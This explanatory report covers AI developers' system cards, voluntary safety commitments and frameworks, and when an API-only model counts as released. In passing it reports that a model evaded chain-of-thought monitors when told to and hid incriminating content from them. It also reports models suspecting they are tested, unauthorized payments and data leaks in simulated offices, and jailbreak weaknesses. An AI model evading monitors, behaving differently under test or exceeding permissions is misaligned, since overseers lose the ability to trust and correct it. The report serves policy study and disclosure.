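# Publishing the safety and alignment measures taken with each AI model release, including API-only releases

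## What is published when an AI model is released, and what is an API-only release?

Many AI companies release a new model with a safety document that describes the harm the model could do or help with, how they tested for it, and the protections they put in place. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, call this document a system card. Google prefers model cards, and Microsoft writes "transparency notes" for its Copilot products, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat. A release disclosure is any public document on the safety of one named model, whatever its developer calls it. It can run to more than 200 pages, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does.

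Outsiders depend on these documents because they can check so little themselves. How much they can check depends on how the company lets them access the model.

### Chat product, API or download

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Most people use models only through a chat product such as ChatGPT, which has other parts they never see, including standing instructions from the company (the system prompt), filters on requests and replies, and tools such as web search. Sometimes the answer comes from a different model. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has filters for risky cybersecurity and biology requests. When one of them blocks a request, Anthropic serves a reply from an older model instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug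 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Chat users can judge the product as a whole by its answers, but they cannot easily test its parts.

An application programming interface, or API, connects one program to another. A customer's software sends text to the company's servers and gets the model's output back, and the company charges by the amount of text. The customer writes the standing instructions and builds a product around them. An API allows more inspection than a chat window does, because a researcher can run thousands of test questions and count the bad answers without the company's own chat instructions affecting the results. But researchers cannot access the weights, the training data or the company's filters, and the company decides which settings customers can change. For instance, developers cannot switch off the reasoning step in Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's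 *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, which is called an open-weight release. Outsiders can then run the model on their own machines, study its internal workings, retrain it, and leave out any filter the developer used. With a closed model, only the developer and people it gives access to can do these things. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, for example, includes an analysis of the model's internals that no API customer could repeat. Even people who download a model's weights do not automatically get its training data or safety test records, which the developer has to provide separately.

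In an API-only release, outsiders can send requests to a model through an API but cannot download it or use it in the company's own chat product. People often use the phrase more loosely. TecAdmin lists eight models from November 2026 and calls all of them API-only, meaning only that nobody can download them. Its entry for Fable 5.2 lists Anthropic's chat site and its coding tool, Claude Code, as well as the Claude API and three cloud providers. The release would have been API-only in the strict sense if Anthropic had offered the model only through the API and the cloud providers. OpenAI's November models don't meet the strict definition either, because *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists them as available in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, as well as the API.

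The strict sense of "API-only release" is the useful one here because some protections belong to the chat product and are absent when a customer uses the API. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, mentions a standard prompt against deceptive behavior that is present in all of OpenAI's own products. OpenAI ran its deception tests without that prompt. Its break reminders for teenagers and its tools for parents are also features of ChatGPT. A company that releases a model only through an API leaves many of these protections to its customers, so they have more need to know how the model behaves without them.

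In a restricted-access release, a company opens its API only to selected customers or partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for Mythos. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* covered a restricted release and an open-weight release in the same week, with OpenAI limiting GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers and the Chinese company Baidu publishing a model's weights. Companies also use models in-house, sometimes before any outsider gets them, which is called internal deployment. Laws differ on whether internal deployment or a restricted release triggers a duty to publish.

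### Alignment measures, safeguards and test results

An alignment measure is a step in training or testing meant to make the model itself behave as intended. OpenAI describes teaching Astra to understand its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should act, using a large and varied set of examples from real situations. OpenAI also trained Astra to recognize prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the model. The one-paragraph account doesn't include the number of examples, a method that another laboratory could follow, or evidence that the training worked.

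A safeguard is a protection placed around the model. OpenAI says it monitors all external use of Astra with tools for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its user's intent. OpenAI could keep that monitoring in place if it replaced Astra with another model. Models with identical weights can also have different safeguards, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary of the Astra card, calls alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. The two are connected because OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The change in the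 model had weakened the monitoring, even though Astra did better than its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests.

A test result depends on the setup the company tested. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated offices with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each could be completed safely. Astra caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then repeated the test with a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user. The rates fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol.

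Readers need both pairs of numbers. Written instructions removed more than half of the trouble for Sol but very little for Astra, presumably because training had already dealt with most of it. The 18.8% alone would overstate the risk to ordinary users of Sol, who get the confirmation policy by default, and a comparison of only the 8.0% and the 3.0% does not show how much the model itself had changed. Test conditions also matter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate when acting as an agent, but Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards that customers get.

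Test results have a weakness that is harder to fix, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in use. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. According to Help Net Security, the company concluded that this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict.

### From model cards to system cards

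In 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short, readable document to accompany a machine-learning model and explain what it is for and how to use it responsibly. Model cards are now common for downloadable models.

In work on "system-level transparency", researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, argued that risk arises from the data, the model and the product together, so a document on the model alone misses part of it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare the model to an engine, which nobody can drive without the rest of the car. Meta later published 22 system cards about the systems that rank posts, videos and search results on its platforms. It wrote them for ordinary users, and they have little in common with today's long reports on weapons and sabotage.

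The practice of publishing those reports comes more directly from OpenAI. In *System Cards Go Hard*, a blog post for the testing company Promptfoo, Fakier tentatively traces the first system card to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, and dates the regular practice to GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic later adopted the practice.

The terms "model card" and "system card" are still not used consistently. In the change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an entry of 6 February corrects "model card" to "system card" on page 13, but an entry four days later refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". Some models also don't have their own document. OpenAI covered GPT-5.2 in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, and it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card as an appendix. Anyone counting which releases had a disclosure has to decide whether to include models covered this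 way.

### What a system card contains, and who reads it

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a fair guide to the usual contents. Its parts come in this order:

1. An executive summary.
2. An introduction on training data, permitted uses and outside testers.
3. Tests for catastrophic risks: help with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and harm from a model acting on its own.
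4. Tests of hacking ability, and of the safeguards against its misuse.
5. Responses to harmful requests, with separate tests on child safety, mental health and political bias.
6. Safety when the model works as an agent, using a computer or writing and running code.
7. An alignment assessment, covering honesty, misbehavior and attempts to get around oversight.
8. An assessment of the model's own possible welfare.
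9. Scores on tests of general ability.
10. An appendix.

OpenAI arranges similar material differently. The Astra card starts with a safety overview, training data and internal deployment, then covers refusals, attempts to break the safety training, health answers, factual errors and finally alignment. The tests for catastrophic risks are in chapter 10, on page 71. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published ten weeks later, those tests come right after internal deployment.

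A card can also change after release. OpenAI made six entries in the Astra card's change log within four weeks. One corrected the model's scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly, and another added limitations to the alignment chapter.

Business customers read the cards to decide whether and how to use a model. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, the stated uses show a buyer what is out of bounds, the test scores suggest where a person should check the output, and the known weaknesses point to extra controls the buyer may need. They also complain that companies follow no common format, which makes products hard to compare. Developers building on an API have a more immediate interest in the cards. Fakier points to a finding in Anthropic's card for Claude 4 that people with API access can write the opening words of the model's reply, which sometimes draws out harmful content.

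Researchers and commentators use the cards to check a company's reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews OpenAI's November card section by section and credits the company for openly reporting that the model had become less resistant to attack. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the documents into trading cards so that readers can compare companies' safety evidence and find gaps in it. Journalists also report on the cards. When Astra came out, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* said the safety disclosures mattered more than the advertised gains in ability, and led with the difficulty of monitoring the model.

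Regulators are a newer audience for system cards. Anthropic now tests its models against a separate compliance framework, which it wrote for California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, and reports the results there.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company-wide policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what the company must do when it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, counted twelve companies with such a policy. All twelve policies provide for protections when a model goes into use. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for new protections, and eight name conditions under which the company would halt development.

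The framework sets out the general rules, and the system card describes how the company applied them to one model. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which requires them even during development. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model reached Critical for cybersecurity and describes the steps it then took internally, including encrypting the model's files and pausing any internal work that did not yet meet the new controls.

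The rule is often too loose to settle the case. Under Anthropic's framework, a model crosses the higher of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. No single test score determines this. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short, citing its weak original ideas and poor judgment. The next card reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed but asked what score would have changed it.

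Mowshowitz disputed another verdict outright, this one on Anthropic's threshold for models that dramatically speed up research. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress due to AI, and it also judged Mythos 5.2 to be below it. METR had just estimated a speed-up inside Anthropic of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate does not prove Anthropic wrong, because it concerned a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considered reasonably close in ability, but it does put the company near its own threshold. Outsiders could see this only because Anthropic had published the test it was applying.

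Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report covering all its models. The August report describes the company's models and protections as they stood on 15 July. The system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, mostly records what changes in that report because of the new model. A reader who wants the full argument that Fable 5.1 is safe to release therefore needs the framework and the risk report as well as the card.

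## Which companies have promised to publish, and what did they promise?

AI companies have made voluntary promises to publish safety information, in two joint declarations (2023 and 2024) and in their own policies. The promises differ in which models they cover and how soon the company must publish. They often use terms such as "public release" or "deployment" without explaining how those terms apply to an API.

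### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth commitment, they agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope".

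Each report should include the safety tests the company ran, the model's important weaknesses, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies also agreed to describe their safety procedures in these reports. They may hold back results on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. The reports do not have to explain how the company trained the model to behave well, so they could meet these requirements and still leave out most alignment measures.

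The promise covers only models "within scope", which under the July commitments are those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, almost every major model released today is within scope. If it means the date of each new release, a company has promised a report only when its model is more powerful than every model already available. The named examples favor the 2023 reading, but the text is ambiguous.

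The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that eight more companies, including Nvidia, had joined in September. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has the same clause on reports but covers models more powerful than the signatory's own current most advanced model. This scope can require reports from a company behind the frontier, which could otherwise have signed without ever having to publish one. But if "current" again means at the date of each release, a company that launches its best model in March and a cheaper, weaker one in June has to report only on the March model.

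Neither text defines a public release. If any paying customer can sign up for an API, it seems fair to call the launch public, even if the model never appears in a chat product. A release to a few chosen partners is much harder to call public. The texts mention APIs only once, in a promise to build tools for checking whether a company's system generated a piece of audio or video. Neither text sets a deadline, so a company could publish its report two months after release and still comply with the wording.

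The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. A company might now argue that California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, has ended the commitments, although that law deals with catastrophic risks and the commitments also cover fairness and bias.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The UK government said they came from regions including the US, China and the Middle East. Four more joined later, and the UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025. The twenty signatories include Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI, the French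 company Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) also signed.

The signatories agreed to assess severe risks, decide which risks would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Clause VII of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from ETO AGORA's online archive of AI policies, commits them to "public transparency on the implementation" of the other clauses. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The clause leaves that judgment to each company. Companies should still share withheld details with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

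Clause VII is a promise about how a company manages risk, and a company could keep it without publishing a document on any particular model. The clause therefore applies in the same way whether a model is released through an API, in a chat product or as a download. The signatories' clearest obligation to the public was to publish a framework. Based on the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at most twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025.

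### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy on severe harm, which it defines as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In Version 2, from 2025, OpenAI promises that for "major deployments" it will publish the scope of its testing, the results for each category of dangerous capability it tracks, its reasons for deploying the model, and any other decisive information. If the model is beyond the High level, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarize any of this, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety.

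OpenAI does not define "major deployments" in the clause, but it is fairly specific about what it must test. The testing rules cover every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, some agents that only its own staff use, and major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights or allowing customers to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). OpenAI therefore has to test a frontier model before releasing it, even if the release is API-only, but it has to publish the results only if it regards the release as major.

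OpenAI made a firmer promise in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the blog post that introduced version 2. It said it would "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release" and gave six earlier examples, including GPT-4.5 and the web-browsing agent Operator. This promise doesn't depend on which releases count as major, and it commits OpenAI to publishing the findings at the time of release. But "frontier" is still vague, which became important when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API in 2025.

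Both promises cover less than the system cards OpenAI publishes. OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Tests for deception or unauthorized actions are not a separate category, and apply mainly when a model has reached a dangerous level and OpenAI relies on the model's good behavior as one of the protections against severe harm.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fills that gap. OpenAI wrote it to meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice, and it covers models that meet the legal definitions. It addresses four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control includes a model's ability to deceive people and evade monitoring, so the framework covers part of what OpenAI reports under alignment. When it published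 the framework on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Under the newer framework, OpenAI records its risk assessment in a formal report for each covered model. It also publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". This commitment ties publication to the launch and applies to external releases of any type. But OpenAI decides how much detail to include, and "other reporting" could be a short blog post.

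Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI's wording is too weak to bind it to any safety practices. The publication clause is among the stronger parts of the framework because it begins "We will release". By contrast, OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's capabilities only if it judges that the deployment needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

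### Anthropic

Anthropic's main promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, is to publish Risk Reports on a regular schedule. It rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Under version 3.1, the reports come every three to six months and cover all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, according to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety documents. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, changed the rules on updates between the regular reports.

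Risk Reports must cover alignment in more depth than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. Each report must cover the ways a model could cause harm, tests of capability and alignment, the protections in place, and a judgment of whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must approve it. In some cases, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the board, must also approve it. Version 3.2 of the policy gave the trust a larger role in requesting outside reviews and approving the reviewers.

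A fixed schedule helps API customers because Anthropic cannot avoid a report by calling a release minor. However, a model released just after one report could be in use for months before the next. Anthropic's system cards fill that gap. Its February 2026 Risk Report describes them as documents that accompany individual releases, but this is a description of what Anthropic does, which is weaker than the schedule it has set itself for Risk Reports.

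Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and the risk that a model sabotages its developers' work or escapes their control. Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic can therefore loosen the voluntary policy, but California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

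### Google

Google promised to publish its fullest document, a "detailed technical report", once per model family. The next was due after the Gemini 2.5 series became generally available. At the time, Google was calling its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, quoted Google's wording in a comparison of seven developers' safety documents from 2025.

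Under this wording, Google can let customers build on a preview before it has to publish the full report, and it decides when the preview ends. Because each model family gets one report, a smaller model added later does not need its own. The White House commitments, which Google signed in 2023, contain no exception for previews.

In the meantime, customers had a 17-page model card that Google had published for the preview, about half of it on dangerous capabilities. The card also covered tests of whether the model could get around human oversight, though these measured its ability to do so, not its tendency.

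Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also has a Frontier Safety Framework. According to Samadi, it provides for public model cards and reports on how the laboratory applied its rules. It reserves some disclosures for governments or other organizations when a model poses a serious risk to public safety that Google has not yet reduced. There are good reasons to tell a government first about an unfixed danger, but the public may then learn less about the most important findings than about the others.

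### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI

All five companies have published safety frameworks, but a framework does not by itself commit a company to publishing a document on each model. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft promised in writing to report on individual models when they signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and Nvidia did the same when it signed the September version. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Seoul commitments.

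The frameworks also differ in which risks a company would have to report on if it published its results. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded these differences:

- Meta covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.
- Amazon and Microsoft covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, and Microsoft also included other forms of advanced autonomy.
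- xAI covered malicious use and loss of control.
- Nvidia covered cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, and was unusual in adding large-scale unlawful discrimination.

Meta has since extended its framework to cover loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety. METR also found that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft specified when or how often they would test their models, while xAI and Nvidia did not. A company with no testing schedule can truthfully say it has published all its results even if it has few.

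xAI has a more basic problem. Reviewers for the index found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to its decisions about release. Even a full report from xAI would therefore leave readers unsure whether a bad result could have stopped the launch.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute reported that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published no safety framework by mid-2026, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. Of these four companies, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey, so the findings on the other three rest on public material. That is enough evidence here, because a framework does not serve its purpose if outsiders cannot find it.

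Mistral and Z.ai are still listed as Seoul signatories, so both had agreed to publish a framework by February 2025. The institute's reviewers thought the three Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and they criticized the companies for leaving safety to the government.

These companies still publish some information about their models, even without a framework. DeepSeek released a 22-page technical report on R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, but the Future of Life Institute found nothing in it on safety tests. Zhipu's report on GLM-4 had about one page on safety out of twelve and a half. In 2026, the reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

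### The promises compared

| Who promised | What they will publish | Trigger | Deadline | Exceptions | API access | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (White House) | Report on safety tests, limits, societal risks and adversarial testing | Significant public release of a model beyond the industry frontier | None | Dangerous-capability results that are irresponsible to publish | Not named | July 2023 |
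| Nvidia and seven others (White House) | Same report | Significant public release of a model beyond the company's own best | None | Same | Not named | September 2023 |
| Twenty signatories, including xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (Seoul) | Safety framework, and information on how they apply it | None tied to a model | Framework by February 2025 | Increased risk; sensitive commercial information | Makes no difference | May 2024 |
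| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, version 2) | Test scope and results, reasons for deploying, safeguards above High | "Major deployments" | None in the clause; "with each frontier model release" in the blog post | Redaction or summary, for example for intellectual property or safety | Not named; testing rules cover external deployment | 2025 |
| OpenAI (Frontier Governance Framework) | Details of risk assessments | Launch of a model that meets the legal definitions | At launch | OpenAI chooses the details | Not named; covers external deployment | May 2026 |
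| Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3) | Risk Report on its models as a group | Calendar | Every three to six months | Redactions | Covers all publicly deployed models | February 2026; version 3.3 in May 2026 |
| Google (statement on Gemini 2.5) | Detailed technical report | General availability, once per model family | After general availability; no date | Previews | Not named | 2025 |

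### Written promises and habits

Much of what companies publish goes beyond the promises in the table. For example, the Preparedness Framework does not require the Astra card's chapters on health answers and factual errors, so OpenAI could drop both from its next card without breaking that policy. The White House promise to report important limitations might still cover some of that material. Anthropic also publishes an assessment of its models' possible welfare, which is not among the required contents of a Risk Report.

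Promises are easy to confuse with descriptions of current practice because companies often put them in the same place. "We will release" is a promise, but "We also publish", the wording in OpenAI's newer framework, could be read as either. In its 2025 blog post, OpenAI listed what it had already published and promised to continue.

A company's publishing habits can still help readers more than its promises do. OpenAI's written commitments would allow a much shorter document than the Astra card, and customers choosing a model benefit from what is in the card, whatever OpenAI's reason for writing it. A written promise matters when a card is late, thin or missing, because outsiders can then point to the company's own words instead of only saying that it used to do better.

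### How a company can change its promise

In version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI narrowed its duty to publish without changing the publication clause. It removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities the framework covers and, according to the change log, would from then on handle it "outside the Preparedness Framework". The publication clause requires results for each tracked category, so OpenAI no longer has to publish a persuasion result when it makes a major deployment.

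OpenAI explained publicly that it now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo, and that it decided persuasion did not fit. It argued that society has to deal with many of the risks from persuasion, and said it would keep banning political manipulation in its rules and investigating misuse. OpenAI publishes reports on those investigations, but they describe people it has already caught misusing its products, while a capability test can warn of a problem before release.

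OpenAI had removed the subject from its voluntary policy, but legal requirements brought it back a year later as "harmful manipulation" in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with them. The new commitment is limited. OpenAI sets three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach "exploratory". It also says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

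A company can also fail to update its policy in time. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, saying that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the 2025 post as its description of the framework, so the model seems to have reached that level before the new rules were ready. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it contains, tests and monitors models from training to release, but version 2 still appears to be in force.

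The rules for making changes are fairly light. OpenAI's legal team oversees updates to the company's newer framework and takes important ones to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The company has 30 days after an update to publish the change and its reasons, so the public may be reading an outdated policy for up to a month. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its policy online, so readers can compare the wording.

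The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Publishing a report is much less of a burden than halting a model, so companies face less pressure to abandon promises to publish, but the same executives can rewrite both kinds of promise. When Anthropic supported California's law, it argued that companies could otherwise quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew.

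## When does an API-only model count as released?

In April 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions in its API, where any developer could use them. ChatGPT users didn't get the new model. OpenAI was instead adding many of the improvements to GPT-4o, the older model in ChatGPT, according to its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. The company published no system card, and critics accused it of skimping on safety work. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, according to Windows Central's *Am I crazy or is GPT-4.1 the best model for coding?* (2025).

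Most promises and laws tie publication to a model's release, so a company's duty to publish depends on what counts as a release.

### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

On 14 May 2025, a month after the API launch, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-4.1 mini the default small model for everyone, including free users. Michelle Pokrass, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company had planned to keep the model "api only" but that users had asked for it (VentureBeat, 2025).

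OpenAI still published no system card, but it put GPT-4.1's scores on its new Safety Evaluations Hub, a website that shows test results for several models. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 out of 1 for avoiding unsafe replies to standard harmful requests, and 0.86 on harder ones. It scored 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, behind GPT-4o mini and o3. It scored 0.71 on handling conflicts between the system prompt and the user's message.

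The last two numbers matter most to API customers, who work without ChatGPT's instructions and protections. These customers had been building on GPT-4.1 for a month when the hub opened. None of the scores VentureBeat reported concerned the three dangers OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the company's reasons for skipping the card on the day GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT. He said the model had no new modalities (kinds of input or output), offered no new ways of interacting with it, and was no more intelligent than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. Its safety considerations were therefore "substantial" but different from those of a frontier model, he said. These reasons concern how GPT-4.1 compares with other models, so they apply equally to an API and a chat product. If OpenAI had skipped the card because the launch was API-only, it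 should have published one in May, when the model reached ChatGPT.

GPT-4.1's rank depends on the test, however. In the launch post, OpenAI reported that it solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs. That was more than any other model in the comparison, including o3-mini (49.3%), o1 (41.0%) and GPT-4.5 (38.0%). But GPT-4.1 scored lower than o1 on a set of very hard science questions (66.3% against 75.7%) and lower than o3-mini on a mathematics competition (48.1% against 87.3%). A buyer who wanted a coding model could reasonably have called GPT-4.1 OpenAI's best, although the comparison did not include o3, the model Heidecke later used as his standard of comparison.

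The treatment of GPT-4.5 makes the decision harder to defend. OpenAI had published safety findings for that model. In the GPT-4.1 launch post, it said it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API in July because GPT-4.1 matched or outperformed it on many key capabilities at much lower cost. Developers who made that switch moved from a model with a published risk assessment to one without.

Jurinčić, whose team at the security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1, told CyberScoop that he saw less difference between frontier models and fine-tuned ones than OpenAI did. He expected many businesses to switch from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI kept comparing the two. His team needed four to five hours to write instructions that worked well, and a less technical company would probably reuse its old ones.

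OpenAI's argument is reasonable for catastrophic risks, because a model less capable than one OpenAI has already assessed probably adds little danger. The argument is much weaker for ordinary failures. A business that replaces one model with another needs to know how their behavior differs, even if neither is at the frontier. OpenAI warned developers that GPT-4.1 could take instructions more literally than they were used to.

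### Public, frontier and generally available

GPT-4.1 was available to any developer, so it would probably have counted as a "public" release under the 2023 White House commitments. That doesn't settle whether it was powerful enough for the commitments to apply.

OpenAI promises to publish findings with each "frontier" release, but it decides which models rank as frontier. The EU's AI Act has a similar category, models that pose "systemic risk", but a regulator decides which models belong in it. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A company can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it must support the argument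 with evidence such as test results, and it cannot rely on its safeguards to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

The Commission then decides whether to accept the argument, and the company's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission rejects it, the model counts as a systemic-risk model from the moment it met the legal conditions, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick. OpenAI could have used this procedure to argue that a model like GPT-4.1 was not among the most advanced, but its own public statement would not have settled the matter.

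Google promises a full technical report only once a model reaches "general availability", the stage after "preview". These labels are a poor guide to how many people use a model. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" in February 2025, sold access to it through the API, and scheduled its removal for July while still calling it a preview. Under a rule like Google's, OpenAI would never have had to publish a full report on GPT-4.5, though it did publish its findings.

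### What "deploy" means in California

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a new frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". An API launch clearly fits this definition because customers use the model and combine it with their own software, even though they can't copy or change its weights. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, doesn't require payment and makes no exception for previews.

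The model's rank doesn't matter either, because California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes later, so a company can't take a large model, train it a little more, and count only the extra training. The law took effect after GPT-4.1 launched, but under it, Heidecke's comparison with o3 would be irrelevant to whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model.

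But the law does not cover a very capable model trained with less computing power than its threshold, and outsiders often cannot check how much was used. It is also unclear how to count the computing power behind a distilled model, a smaller model that learns from a larger one's output. The law counts computing power used for changes to "a preceding foundation model", but a developer could argue that the smaller model is new and that the larger one's training doesn't count. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and consider whether people other than the developer can verify which models the law covers.

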